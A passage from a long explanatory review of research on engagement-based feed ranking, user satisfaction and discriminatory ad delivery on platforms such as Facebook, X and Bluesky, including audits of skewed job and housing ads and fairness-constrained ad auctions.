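The comparison also does not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. Platforms' normal rankings include many other factors, such as penalties for low-quality sources, and losing some of these probably explains part of the rise in untrustworthy posts. In addition, only the participants' feeds changed, while their friends and the pages they followed went on posting for an audience with ranked feeds.

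Other tests suggest that the effect on use builds over time. When Facebook tested a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a paper published in 2022 found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

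For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 people in February 2023, all Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

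The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |

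Twitter's own A/B tests showed that people spent more time on the algorithmic feed than on a chronological one. But study participants liked the algorithm's choices only slightly more overall than the chronological feed, and liked its political choices less. The algorithm probably did better on other topics, since its overall score was positive.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It had less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's feed, and readers felt happier. However, this was mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Giving people what they say they want could therefore leave them hearing less from people they disagree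 with. The researchers reduced this problem by putting the less hostile tweet first when a reader liked two equally.

The participants came from a site where people do small tasks for pay, and they were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also judged tweets one at a time in a survey. A person may say she doesn't want more tweets like a tweet about a hospital closing, yet be glad she saw it.

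### Turning X's algorithm on and off

After Twitter became X, users could still choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they paid active US users to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

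| Outcome | Turned on | Turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, as reported by users | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD, not significant |
| Well-being | no significant change | no significant change |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | no significant change |

Turning the algorithm on made people use X more but had no detectable effect on their happiness. This is weak evidence that the feed did not affect well-being. The best estimate was a fall of 0.03 standard deviations, with a range, implied by the published P value, from a fall of about 0.10 to a rise of about 0.04. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05, so the study could easily have missed an effect of normal size. The survey questions were also about life in general, and people can be annoyed with a feed without being less satisfied with their lives.

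X's algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed did. People who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues argue that people go on following such accounts after they turn it off, which would explain why turning it off didn't change their views. If so, the algorithm still affects what people see in a chronological feed, because it influenced whom they follow. The tests of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram would have the same weakness.

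The experiment relied on people's own reports of how much they used X, and mostly also of whether they kept to the assigned feed. The people who turned the algorithm on had earlier chosen to avoid it, so they may have reacted differently from people who had always used the default.

### Random and less hostile feeds

A random feed removes the profile's influence more completely. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) studied an experiment in which an Indian video platform similar to TikTok replaced personalised rankings with random posts for about a month in early 2023. The experiment covered 8 million users.

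People with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts, a category that includes hateful posts about minorities. Most of the drop happened because people with more interest in such posts used the platform less. They engaged more with the toxic posts they did find, and survey answers suggest that some users moved to other platforms. The personalised feed had been giving these users something they would seek out elsewhere, which supports the revealed-preference view of what they want. This does not show that they were glad to see the posts, and their enjoyment would not reflect the effect on the people the posts attacked. *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media* (Kalra, 2023), the registration of the experiment, also lists plans to measure users' well-being and what they would pay for personalisation, which would be more direct evidence of a benefit.

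Random posts are a poor alternative to a ranked feed, so researchers have also tested better alternatives. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find hostile partisan posts in the feeds of 1,256 X users, then moved those posts up or down for ten days. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people whose feeds became less hostile spent less time on X. A platform that judged the change by time spent would have rejected it.

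An eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky comes closer to measuring satisfaction. Its 2,000 participants were Democrats and Republicans who had been active on Bluesky during the 2024 presidential election. Each got a chronological feed, a feed ranked by predicted engagement, or a feed that made toxic posts and people who post constantly less prominent. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts without making Bluesky less enjoyable. If that holds on larger platforms, some of what engagement ranking promotes adds little to people's enjoyment.

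### Return visits and survey answers

Platforms can reply that they track retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, and ask users what they think of individual posts, rather than simply maximising clicks or minutes spent.

Retention is better evidence of satisfaction than session length. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit shows that she expects to gain something. It doesn't show how much, because she would return for a small gain as well as a large one. Outside the model, people also return because their friends use the same app.

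Long experiments show that improving a feed's quality can increase retention even when it doesn't increase short-term engagement. Cunningham and colleagues describe how YouTube ranked videos lower if it classed them as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Conversely, Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. A two-week test would have favoured the worse feed in both cases.

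A shop can judge customers' satisfaction from returns and repeat purchases, but a social media platform mostly has to ask its users. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts in their rankings. Because few people answer, the platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in answers.

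The question's wording also matters, because almost any post can pass as "worth your time", so the answers don't separate good posts from acceptable ones. YouTube dealt with this by making most of the answer options positive, up to "absolutely outstanding".

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began ranking political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, it ranked posts using predictions of what people would dislike, based on clicks on the small cross that hides a post. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and highly inflammatory viral posts became 8 to 10% less common. Clicks on the cross are rare, however, as only a few per cent of users on most platforms ever use the controls that change their feed, apart from choosing whom to follow.

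The workshop's participants reported that some survey models were correlated with retention, but in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. Meta has since published some about Reels, Facebook's short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers, "How well does this video match your interests?" Of the videos that Meta's earlier methods had identified as a match, viewers said only 48.3% were. Meta then trained a model to predict the answers and used it in ranking. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) says Meta reported better matches and retention.

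This improves on counting likes. But at two in the morning, a viewer may watch a celebrity video that matches her interests perfectly and still wish she had gone to bed. Asking viewers the next day whether the session was time well spent would come closer to their considered judgment.

Even big changes in ranking barely affect how satisfied people say they are with a platform. In 2018, Facebook began to favour posts that it expected to prompt what it called meaningful social interactions. The number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being compared with a group that had kept the old ranking for six months. An average can also hide larger effects on a minority. For example, a stream of diet videos may harm someone with an eating disorder even if most viewers are unaffected.

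### Meta's gains in time spent

Meta announced for the third quarter of 2025 that better recommendations had led people to spend 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads. These increases are difficult to interpret for the same reasons. Suppose the clerk's sessions grow by 5%, from 10 videos to 10.5. If her feed has become more interesting, its value to her rises by 5%, from 5 to 5.25. If it has become harder to stop watching, with p at one-third, the value falls by 10%, to 4.5.

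The retention result that Meta published for Reels in January 2026 makes a loss to viewers less likely for that product, but it doesn't show how much they gained. Meta's figures also don't show where the extra time came from. If people spent it on Facebook instead of TikTok, Meta took time from a rival and users may have gained very little. If they slept less, they may be worse off.

Meta could make such figures more informative by publishing survey results with them. It already tests its products on random groups of users, so it could report whether the group that spent 5% more time also rated that time as better spent, and whether the difference lasted for a year.

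### Recommenders that follow the user's own aims

Some researchers want recommender systems to be designed directly around what users would endorse. One proposal is that a system should suggest something only when there is good reason to think it will help. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies this to outings, where a bad suggestion wastes travel time and money. Its system recommends an outing only if the probability that the benefit exceeds the cost is above a chosen threshold.

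Suppose an evening at a restaurant across town is worth £30 to someone on average, with a standard deviation of £20, and getting there costs £25. If the value follows a bell curve, the trip has about a 60% chance of being worth it. With a threshold of 70%, the system would not recommend it. It would recommend a café worth £20 on average, with the same standard deviation and a travel cost of £5, because that trip has a 77% chance of being worth it. A feed could apply the same test by weighing a video's value to the viewer against the time she spends watching, though it would first need a good estimate of that value. Uğurel and Yabe have tested the idea only on simulated travellers.

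Users could also tell an AI assistant what they want, for example, "Show me less about celebrities and nothing after eleven." Participants in the 2024 workshop thought this was promising, but doubted that people who ignore a simple button would write instructions.

In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose giving each user a software agent that collects suggestions from several platforms and picks the best one for the user. But platforms have a reason to exaggerate how well their items fit. In the researchers' model, if the agent believes every description, all the platforms may claim a perfect match, leaving the agent to choose at random.

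The agent can protect the user by learning how much each platform exaggerates its ratings. If a platform rates an item at 0.9 for the user and it turns out to be worth 0.5, an agent that corrects for half of the error will subtract 0.2 from that platform's next rating. But the agent learns only from items the user actually tries, so the more platforms it consults, the more disappointing items the user may have to try first. In a simulated market, this method eventually left users better off than staying with one platform. In an experiment based on Amazon data, it corrected some of the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform.

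## How the same data produces discrimination

Profiling is useful because it treats people differently. If everyone's history led to the same predictions, a platform could do no better than show everyone whatever is popular. But what people watch, read and buy differs on average between women and men, between racial groups and between generations, so predictions based on that behaviour differ too. Suppose most people who watch accounting lessons are women. Software that shows a bookkeeping job to people who watch those lessons will reach mostly women, even if nobody at the employer or the platform considered anyone's sex.

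### How a profile reveals sex, race or age

A proxy is a data point that predicts a protected characteristic, such as sex, race or age, without being one. Most proxies are weak on their own, but a few together can predict a characteristic well. Suppose half of a service's users are women, and following a certain shop is twice as common among women as among men. The odds that a follower is a woman are then 2 to 1, a 67% chance. If the same person does two more things that are each twice as common among women, the odds rise to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%. With five such clues in total, they are 32 to 1, or 97%. This assumes that the clues are independent. Real clues overlap, so a platform needs more of them, but it may have thousands.

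In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel tested how much people's Facebook likes reveal about them, using data from about 58,000 volunteers. Given one Black and one white American, their model could tell which was which 95% of the time. It could tell a gay man from a straight man 88% of the time.

A recommender system can also treat women and men differently without estimating anyone's sex. Matrix factorisation represents each user as a set of numbers calculated only from the songs they play. If women and men tend to play different songs, one of those numbers may largely separate the two groups, and deleting the "sex" field from the database will change little.

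### When advertisers choose the group

Discrimination is most direct when an advertiser picks who may see an ad. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica, a US news organisation, placed housing ads on Facebook that excluded people with particular "ethnic affinities", as Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) recount in *Discrimination through optimization*. A year later, ProPublica reported that dozens of companies were using Facebook to keep job ads away from older workers. Facebook later agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex and some kinds of location.

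An advertiser can still select a group through proxies, and may do so by accident. Platforms let advertisers upload a list of people and ask for a "lookalike audience" of similar people. If a firm with 90 male and 10 female engineers uploads its staff list, the platform will probably find mostly men, even though the firm may only have wanted people like its best engineers.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) describes an outside audit of Meta's lookalike tool and Special Ad Audiences, a version for housing, job and credit ads. The auditors found that demographic bias persisted despite changes Meta had to make under a 2019 legal settlement.

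### How a neutrally targeted ad can reach mostly men

Even when an advertiser asks to reach everyone, the platform's own choices, mainly in the auction, can skew the ad's audience.

Suppose an employer bids $1 per click for a job ad aimed at 1,000 men and 1,000 women, each of whom opens the app once. If the platform predicts a 1% chance of a click, the employer in effect offers 1 cent per showing. The ad is shown if the highest rival offer is lower. Rival offers are spread evenly over the ranges below. All the numbers are invented, and offers are in cents.

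| What differs between the sexes | Job ad's offer, men / women | Rival offers, men / women | Men who see it | Women who see it | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.8–1.2 / 0.8–1.2 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Predicted clicks are higher for men | 1.1 / 1.0 | 0.8–1.2 / 0.8–1.2 | 750 | 500 | 60% |
| Rivals pay more to reach women | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.8–1.2 / 0.9–1.3 | 500 | 250 | 67% |
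| Both of these | 1.1 / 1.0 | 0.8–1.2 / 0.9–1.3 | 750 | 250 | 75% |
| Women click more, but rivals pay much more to reach them | 1.0 / 1.1 | 0.8–1.2 / 1.0–1.4 | 500 | 250 | 67% |

In the second row, the predicted chance of a click is only 10% higher for men, but 50% more men than women see the ad. The skew is much larger than the difference in predictions because an ad that narrowly loses an auction isn't shown at all. In the third row, the predictions are identical and the skew comes entirely from the bids of other advertisers, who may be selling something unrelated to jobs, such as shoes. The employer could remove that skew by bidding $1.30, which would beat every rival bid for both men and women.

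### Why fewer women saw an ad for science careers

Researchers noticed unequal ad delivery before they could explain it. *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising* describes AdFisher, a tool that ran automated browsers with different Google ad settings and recorded the ads they got. Browsers set to "female" got fewer ads related to high-paying jobs, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Google, the advertisers or something else caused this.

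In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) looked for the cause of a similar gap. They ran a Facebook ad in 191 countries offering information about careers in science and technology, and asked Facebook to show it to both men and women. Facebook showed it about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, or 28% more often to men. Among people aged 35 to 44, men got 45% more showings.

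Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of showings, compared with 0.131%), so a lack of interest does not seem to explain why it reached fewer women. Women also did not use Facebook less than men. The shortfall was no clearer in countries where fewer women work or go to school, which suggests that the software had not learned local prejudices.

Price fits the evidence better. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents, and were on average 5 cents higher for women than for men. The difference was larger for women aged 25 to 44. Advertisers may pay more to reach women because they are more likely to buy; in data from an online retailer, women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their basket. The careers ad had the same maximum bid for everyone, so it would have lost more of the auctions for women, as in the last row of the table.

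Lambrecht and Tucker call this explanation suggestive rather than conclusive, because they couldn't observe the auctions themselves. They also tested only one ad. In smaller US tests on Google's ad network, Instagram and Twitter, the ad was again shown more often to men. The gap was largest on Instagram, where it was shown 9,595 times to men and 1,560 times to women. But men also clicked more often there, so price may not have been the only cause.

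Ali and colleagues found further support for the price explanation by running identical Facebook ads with different budgets. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw the ads when budgets were very low, but under 45% when budgets were high.

### Job and housing ads on Facebook

Two ads that run at the same time with the same budget and audience face the same competitors, so differences in price can't easily explain why they reach different people. Ali and colleagues used this to isolate the effect of an ad's content. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, including ads for 11 kinds of job. Each job ad had five versions, four showing people of different sex and race and one showing nobody.

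Facebook reports the sex of an ad's viewers but not their race. The researchers therefore used public voter records to build audiences in which Black and white voters lived in different areas, so that a viewer's location indicated their race.

In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Among housing ads with identical targeting, some reached an audience that was over 72% Black and others one that was 51% Black.

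The skew in who saw each Facebook ad was there from the start, rather than developing as users clicked. The researchers tested whether software was judging the pictures automatically by making stereotypically male and female images 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square while the image data remained in the file. When they aimed these ads at all US users, the ads with male images reached an audience that was about 60% male, compared with about 45% for the ads with female images. People couldn't have been responding to pictures they couldn't see, so software must have been classifying the images and predicting who would find them relevant.

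These ads show that Facebook's system could produce large skews, but not how large the skew is for a typical job ad. The researchers counted who saw the ads rather than who applied or got a job, so the effect on employment remains unknown.

### Skew among equally qualified people

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test for whether platforms skew the delivery of job ads by sex. The test accounts for the defence a platform could offer that more men are qualified for a job. They advertised pairs of real jobs with similar requirements at companies that employ different proportions of men and women. For example, 98% of Domino's delivery drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. Someone who can deliver pizza can generally deliver groceries, so qualifications would not justify showing the Domino's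 ad to more men than the Instacart ad.

To test whether a gap between the two audiences could be due to chance, the researchers calculated

Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women among the n₁ and n₂ showings of the two ads, and s is the share for both ads together. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as statistically significant. In one LinkedIn test, women got 232 of 426 Instacart showings (54.5%) and 233 of 474 Domino's showings (49.2%). Z is about 1.6, so this gap could well be chance.

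They ran three tests for each of three pairs of jobs on both platforms in February 2021.

| Pair of jobs | Ad expected to reach more women | Significant skew on Facebook | Significant skew on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver, Instacart and Domino's | Instacart | 3 of 3 tests | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer, Netflix and Nvidia | Netflix | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate, a jeweller and a car dealer | The jeweller | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3, only just |

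On Facebook, the ads reproduced the existing make-up of the companies' workforces. The LinkedIn results are encouraging but less certain, because the samples were small and the researchers couldn't determine the sex of 31 to 44% of the viewers. In the Instacart example, the data are consistent with a gap of up to about 12 percentage points.

An employer may also make the skew worse, without knowing it, by asking a platform to find people likely to respond. Imana and colleagues had done this in these tests. When they instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three tests for each pair still showed a significant skew.

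People who are equally qualified for a job may not be equally interested in it. Perhaps more women would rather work for Instacart, and Facebook's software predicted this correctly. The test makes it much harder to defend the skew on grounds of qualifications, but it can't show whether the predictions about interest were right.

### Learning from prejudiced behaviour

A system that learns from clicks can also learn people's prejudices. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) examined the ads that appeared when someone searched for a person's name. Instant Checkmate, which sells public records, placed ads through Google with several wordings, some neutral and others suggesting that the person had been arrested.

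Sweeney searched for 2,184 full names on Google and on the Reuters news site, which carried Google-supplied ads. US parents had given the first names mainly to Black babies, such as DeShawn, or mainly to white babies, such as Jill. On Reuters, about 60% of the ads from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, mentioned arrest when the name was Black-identifying, compared with 48% when it was white-identifying. On Google, the shares were 92% and 80%, and the company's ads also appeared far more often for Black-identifying names. The arrest wording appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

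Sweeney could not establish the cause. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same ad wordings for groups of last names, without regard to first names. If so, the searchers may have produced the difference. Google's software started by showing each wording equally often, then favoured whichever got more clicks. Suppose that for names that sound Black, 12 in 1,000 searchers click on the arrest wording and 10 in 1,000 on the neutral one. If the software ends up showing only the wording that gets more clicks, a slight prejudice among searchers would put the arrest wording in front of everyone who looks up such a name, including employers.

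People may click in ways they would reject on reflection, like the impulsive self in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. In *Automating Automaticity*, a 2023 working paper, Amanda Agan and colleagues argued that quick, automatic choices tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones, so software trained on quick choices should be more biased. A laboratory experiment supported this. They then compared two Facebook systems in the United States and India. The news feed, which learns largely from quick reactions, tended to give less exposure to posts by friends from a different racial or religious group. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, showed no detectable bias of this kind. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that quick reactions caused the bias.

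Skewed delivery can also create a feedback loop, because software that rarely shows lumber jobs to women collects little evidence that any women want them. Ali and colleagues point out that users can remove some of the interests Facebook has inferred about them, but can't correct a negative inference, such as "not interested in working at a lumber yard".

### More recent audits

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) extends the paired-ad method to universities. One pair advertised DeVry University, where 26% of students were Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% were. The researchers found that Meta's delivery of education ads could steer Black users disproportionately towards for-profit colleges. This could harm those users, because earlier studies had found that students at such colleges earned less and defaulted on loans more often than comparable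 students elsewhere.

Skew also occurs outside experiments. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examines a real Google campaign that promoted resources for small-business owners. In some contexts, Google showed the ads disproportionately to people it had labelled male. Google had inferred these labels, so some may have been wrong.

In *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview published by Anadolu Ajansı, a Dutch lawyer describes how the campaign group Global Witness paid to run real job listings on Facebook with gender-neutral words and pictures. Facebook still showed them selectively by sex, and the Dutch human rights institute has since found this practice discriminatory.

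### Worse recommendations for smaller groups

Profiling can also be less accurate for one group than another, even when nobody hides an opportunity from that group. Software usually learns by minimising its total error, and a large group contributes more to the total. Suppose 90 people would rate a song 4 and 10 would rate it 1. If the software had to make a single prediction for everyone, 3.7 would minimise the sum of squared errors. That prediction would be off by 0.3 for the large group and by 2.7 for the small one.

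Personalisation reduces the problem by allowing separate predictions for each user, but may not remove it. A model that describes each user with a limited set of numbers is most accurate overall when those numbers capture the distinctions that matter to most people. It also has fewer similar users to learn from when making predictions about a member of a small group.

*All the Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (2018), by Michael Ekstrand and colleagues, tested common recommendation methods on records from the film-rating site MovieLens and the music service Last.fm. Accuracy differed by users' sex and age, but the smaller group did not always get the worse recommendations. Alessandro Melchiorre and colleagues (2021) tested several methods on a larger set of Last.fm records, in which men outnumbered women, and found significant differences in performance between the sexes. Rebalancing the data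 narrowed the gap only slightly.

These researchers tested whether software could predict what people had already played or rated. A woman whose past listening is harder to predict may still enjoy its recommendations, so a gap in accuracy is weaker evidence of harm than a gap in satisfaction would be.

A group that gets less accurate recommendations than others can still be better off with profiling than without it. Removing profiles may widen the gap between groups, as it did between women and men on Alibaba's homepage.

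### Grouping people by assumed interests

Audits of ad delivery usually compare women with men, or Black people with white people. Wachter (2019), in *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising*, considers less clearly defined groups. Affinity profiling groups people by their assumed interests rather than only by their personal traits. For example, a platform may never label someone as Muslim but may place her in a group interested in Muslim culture. Advertisers can then target or exclude that group, or offer it different prices.

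Some members of the group will not have the trait. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Public at risk of discrimination from online behavioural advertising* gives Wachter's example of someone with many LGBTQ+ friends on Facebook. Advertisers might infer that person's sexual orientation from these friendships, perhaps wrongly, and exclude them from an offer. Wachter applies the legal idea of discrimination by association, treating someone worse because of a connection to a protected group, whether or not they belong to it.

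Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are Muslim. A cookery channel that features halal recipes has 100 followers, 60 of them Muslim. If a landlord excludes the channel's followers from an ad, 30% of the town's Muslims miss it (60 of 200), as do 5% of everyone else (40 of 800). An audit comparing Muslims with non-Muslims would find a gap of 25 percentage points. But it would count the 40 non-Muslim followers in the favoured group, although the landlord excluded them for the same reason as the 60 Muslim followers.

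The idea of discrimination by association covers those 40 people, and it lets someone who complains show that she was harmed without revealing her religion or sexual orientation. But the idea needs a limit, because almost any interest is somewhat more common in one group than another. Excluding people from a flat because they like halal cooking is much more suspect than showing them fewer ads for bacon.

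### Which differences do harm

A difference in what people see is not necessarily unfair. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums, an ad for country music reached an audience that was 80% white, and one for hip-hop reached an audience that was 13% white. They acknowledge that the system may have been matching ads to people's interests, as intended. Someone who would have preferred the other list can find it in seconds, and one person listening to an album doesn't stop anyone else from listening to it.

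Jobs and homes are different because they are scarce and affect people's lives for years. Someone who never sees an ad for a flat may not learn about it until another tenant has moved in. Credit is similar, since someone who never sees an ad for a cheaper loan may take an expensive one. Skewed delivery is also harder to notice than skewed advertising in print, because anyone can buy a magazine aimed at other readers and look at its ads, but a Facebook user can't easily see the ads shown to other people.

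People can also be harmed by seeing too many ads of the wrong kind. *Profiling by Proxy* (2025), a report on Meta by the campaign group Open Rights Group, covers gambling and predatory advertising as well as jobs, housing and credit. A system that shows an ad for an expensive loan to the people most likely to respond may select those who can least afford the loan.

Political ads fall somewhere in between. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) reports that in Sweden, men made up 71% of the people who saw far-right parties' ads on Facebook and Instagram, while women made up 56% of those who saw far-left parties' ads. Parties choose their own targets and their supporters differ by sex, so these shares alone don't show how much the platform contributed. Missing a political ad doesn't deprive anyone of a job opportunity, but voters may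 hear less from parties they might have considered.

Platforms can argue that some skew in job ads also reflects real interests. If more men than women want to work in forestry, an ad that reaches people who want the job will reach more men. None of the audits rules this out entirely. But it can't explain the careers ad, which women clicked on more often, and the transparent images show that Facebook's software was using predictions to deliver ads before anyone had responded.

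Real differences in interest also justify less skew than they may seem to. Suppose 200 of 10,000 men and 100 of 10,000 women would want a certain job, and the employer can pay to show its ad 10,000 times.

| Who sees the ad | Interested men reached | Interested women reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half of each sex | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Men only | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Everyone who is interested, plus 9,700 others | 200 | 100 | 300 |

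If the software has data only on each person's sex, the employer reaches the largest number of interested people by showing the ad only to men. This raises the number reached by a third but excludes every woman who wants the job. If the software could identify the interested individuals, the ad would reach all 300, a third of whom would be women. Better individual predictions could therefore both serve the employer and reduce discrimination, provided that they are based on what each person wants instead of the average for their group.

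## What it costs to reduce discrimination in ad delivery

Platforms can try to reduce discrimination by removing data and targeting options, or by changing who wins their ad auctions. Removing data is simpler but works poorly, because the remaining data still contains proxies for what was removed. Changing the auctions can work better, but it imposes a cost whenever an ad is shown to someone another advertiser would have paid more to reach.

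### Removing data and targeting options

When Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age and sex, it also replaced lookalike audiences for these ads with Special Ad Audiences, which did not use protected characteristics to find similar people.

*Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) tested whether this removed bias by race. The researchers gave both tools a list of 10,000 Black people, then checked how many people from much larger lists of Black and white North Carolinians were in the resulting audiences. The lookalike audience contained 61% of the Black list and 16% of the white one. The Special Ad Audience had a similar skew, perhaps slightly smaller. The researchers call these results only suggestive, because most members of both audiences probably lived outside North Carolina, where the researchers couldn't check their race.

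Excluding race from the profiles could do little to reduce the skew, because Meta doesn't record race and the profiles would still contain data that predicts it. Meta could delete that data until the skew disappeared, but the profiles would lose much of their value. In the experiment by Wernerfelt and colleagues, losing purchase data alone raised the median cost of gaining a customer by 31%.

Removing targeting options also leaves the auction unchanged, so an ad aimed at everyone can still reach mostly men. Removing them may even make the skew harder to fix. An employer could budget separately for reaching women, but Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi note in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019) that platforms often reject such campaigns for fear of discrimination.

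### Requiring a minimum share for each group

Celis and colleagues propose putting the limit into the auction itself. For advertiser i and group j, let q_ij be the chance that the advertiser wins a given ad slot and the person viewing it belongs to the group. The platform looks for the auction that earns the most revenue while keeping

ℓ_ij ≤ q_ij ÷ (q_i1 + q_i2 + … + q_im) ≤ u_ij,

where m is the number of groups, and ℓ_ij and u_ij are the smallest and largest shares of the advertiser's impressions that may go to group j.

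They proved that, under standard assumptions about bids, the best such auction has a simple form. The platform converts each bid into a score reflecting its expected revenue, adds a fixed amount (possibly negative) for each combination of advertiser and group, and picks the highest total. Advertisers still have no reason to misstate what an impression is worth to them, and they can still bid more for the people within a group who interest them most.

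A simplified example shows how the cost grows. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women each see one ad, and advertisers pay what they bid. An employer bids 10 cents to show a job ad to any of them. The highest competing bid is 6 cents for each man, but for women the highest competing bids are spread evenly between 10 and 20 cents. The table shows the most profitable way to meet each rule.

| Rule for the job ad | Men who see it | Women who see it | Platform's revenue | Loss |
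|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | $250.00 | none |
| At least 20% women | 1,000 | 250 | $246.88 | 1.25% |
| At least one-third women | 1,000 | 500 | $237.50 | 5% |
| Half women | 400 | 400 | $218.00 | 12.8% |
| Half women, and no fewer men than before | 1,000 | 1,000 | $200.00 | 20% |

The 20% rule costs the platform little because it adds only 2.5 cents to the job ad's bid for women, which turns away only rivals that bid slightly more than 10 cents. Raising the minimum from 20% to one-third doubles the number of women who see the ad but quadruples the loss, because the platform has to turn away higher bids to reach each additional woman.

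With an equal split, the platform finds it more profitable to take the job ad away from 600 men than to show it to 1,000 women, so fewer women see it than under the weaker one-third rule. Researchers call it levelling down when a system achieves equality by making the better-served group worse off. Preventing this in the example raises the platform's loss from 12.8% to 20%.

Celis and colleagues found a smaller loss when they simulated their auction with about 15 million bids that advertisers had placed on Yahoo search keywords in 2002 and 2003. The data did not include users' sex or race, so the researchers used pairs of keywords to represent pairs of groups. They chose 3,282 pairs for which the ordinary auction gave an unbalanced result. Even when each advertiser had to win both keywords equally often, the platform lost less than 5% of its revenue, and less than 5% of wins moved from one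 advertiser to another.

A platform can lose little revenue by correcting even an extreme skew. Suppose one advertiser bids $1.02 for each man and $0.98 for each woman, while a rival bids $1 for anyone. The first advertiser reaches only men. If the platform divides both groups evenly between the two ads, it loses about 1% of its revenue. The cost therefore depends on how much the bids differ, which may not match how much the audiences differ.

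The 5% figure is a weak guide to what a modern platform would lose. The difference in how advertisers value women and men may be larger or smaller than the difference in how they valued two related keywords in 2002. The simulation also modelled the sale of one slot at a time and did not account for campaigns starting and finishing on different dates. Celis and colleagues list a field test as future work.

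Platforms may also refuse to change an auction they believe is the most profitable. *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination* (2019) therefore proposes leaving the auction unchanged and having advertisers adjust their bids to reach women and men in acceptable proportions.

### How Meta's Variance Reduction System works

Meta's system also adjusts bids. Meta built it under a 2022 settlement with the US government and launched it for US housing ads in early 2023. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), written entirely by Meta employees, describes how it works.

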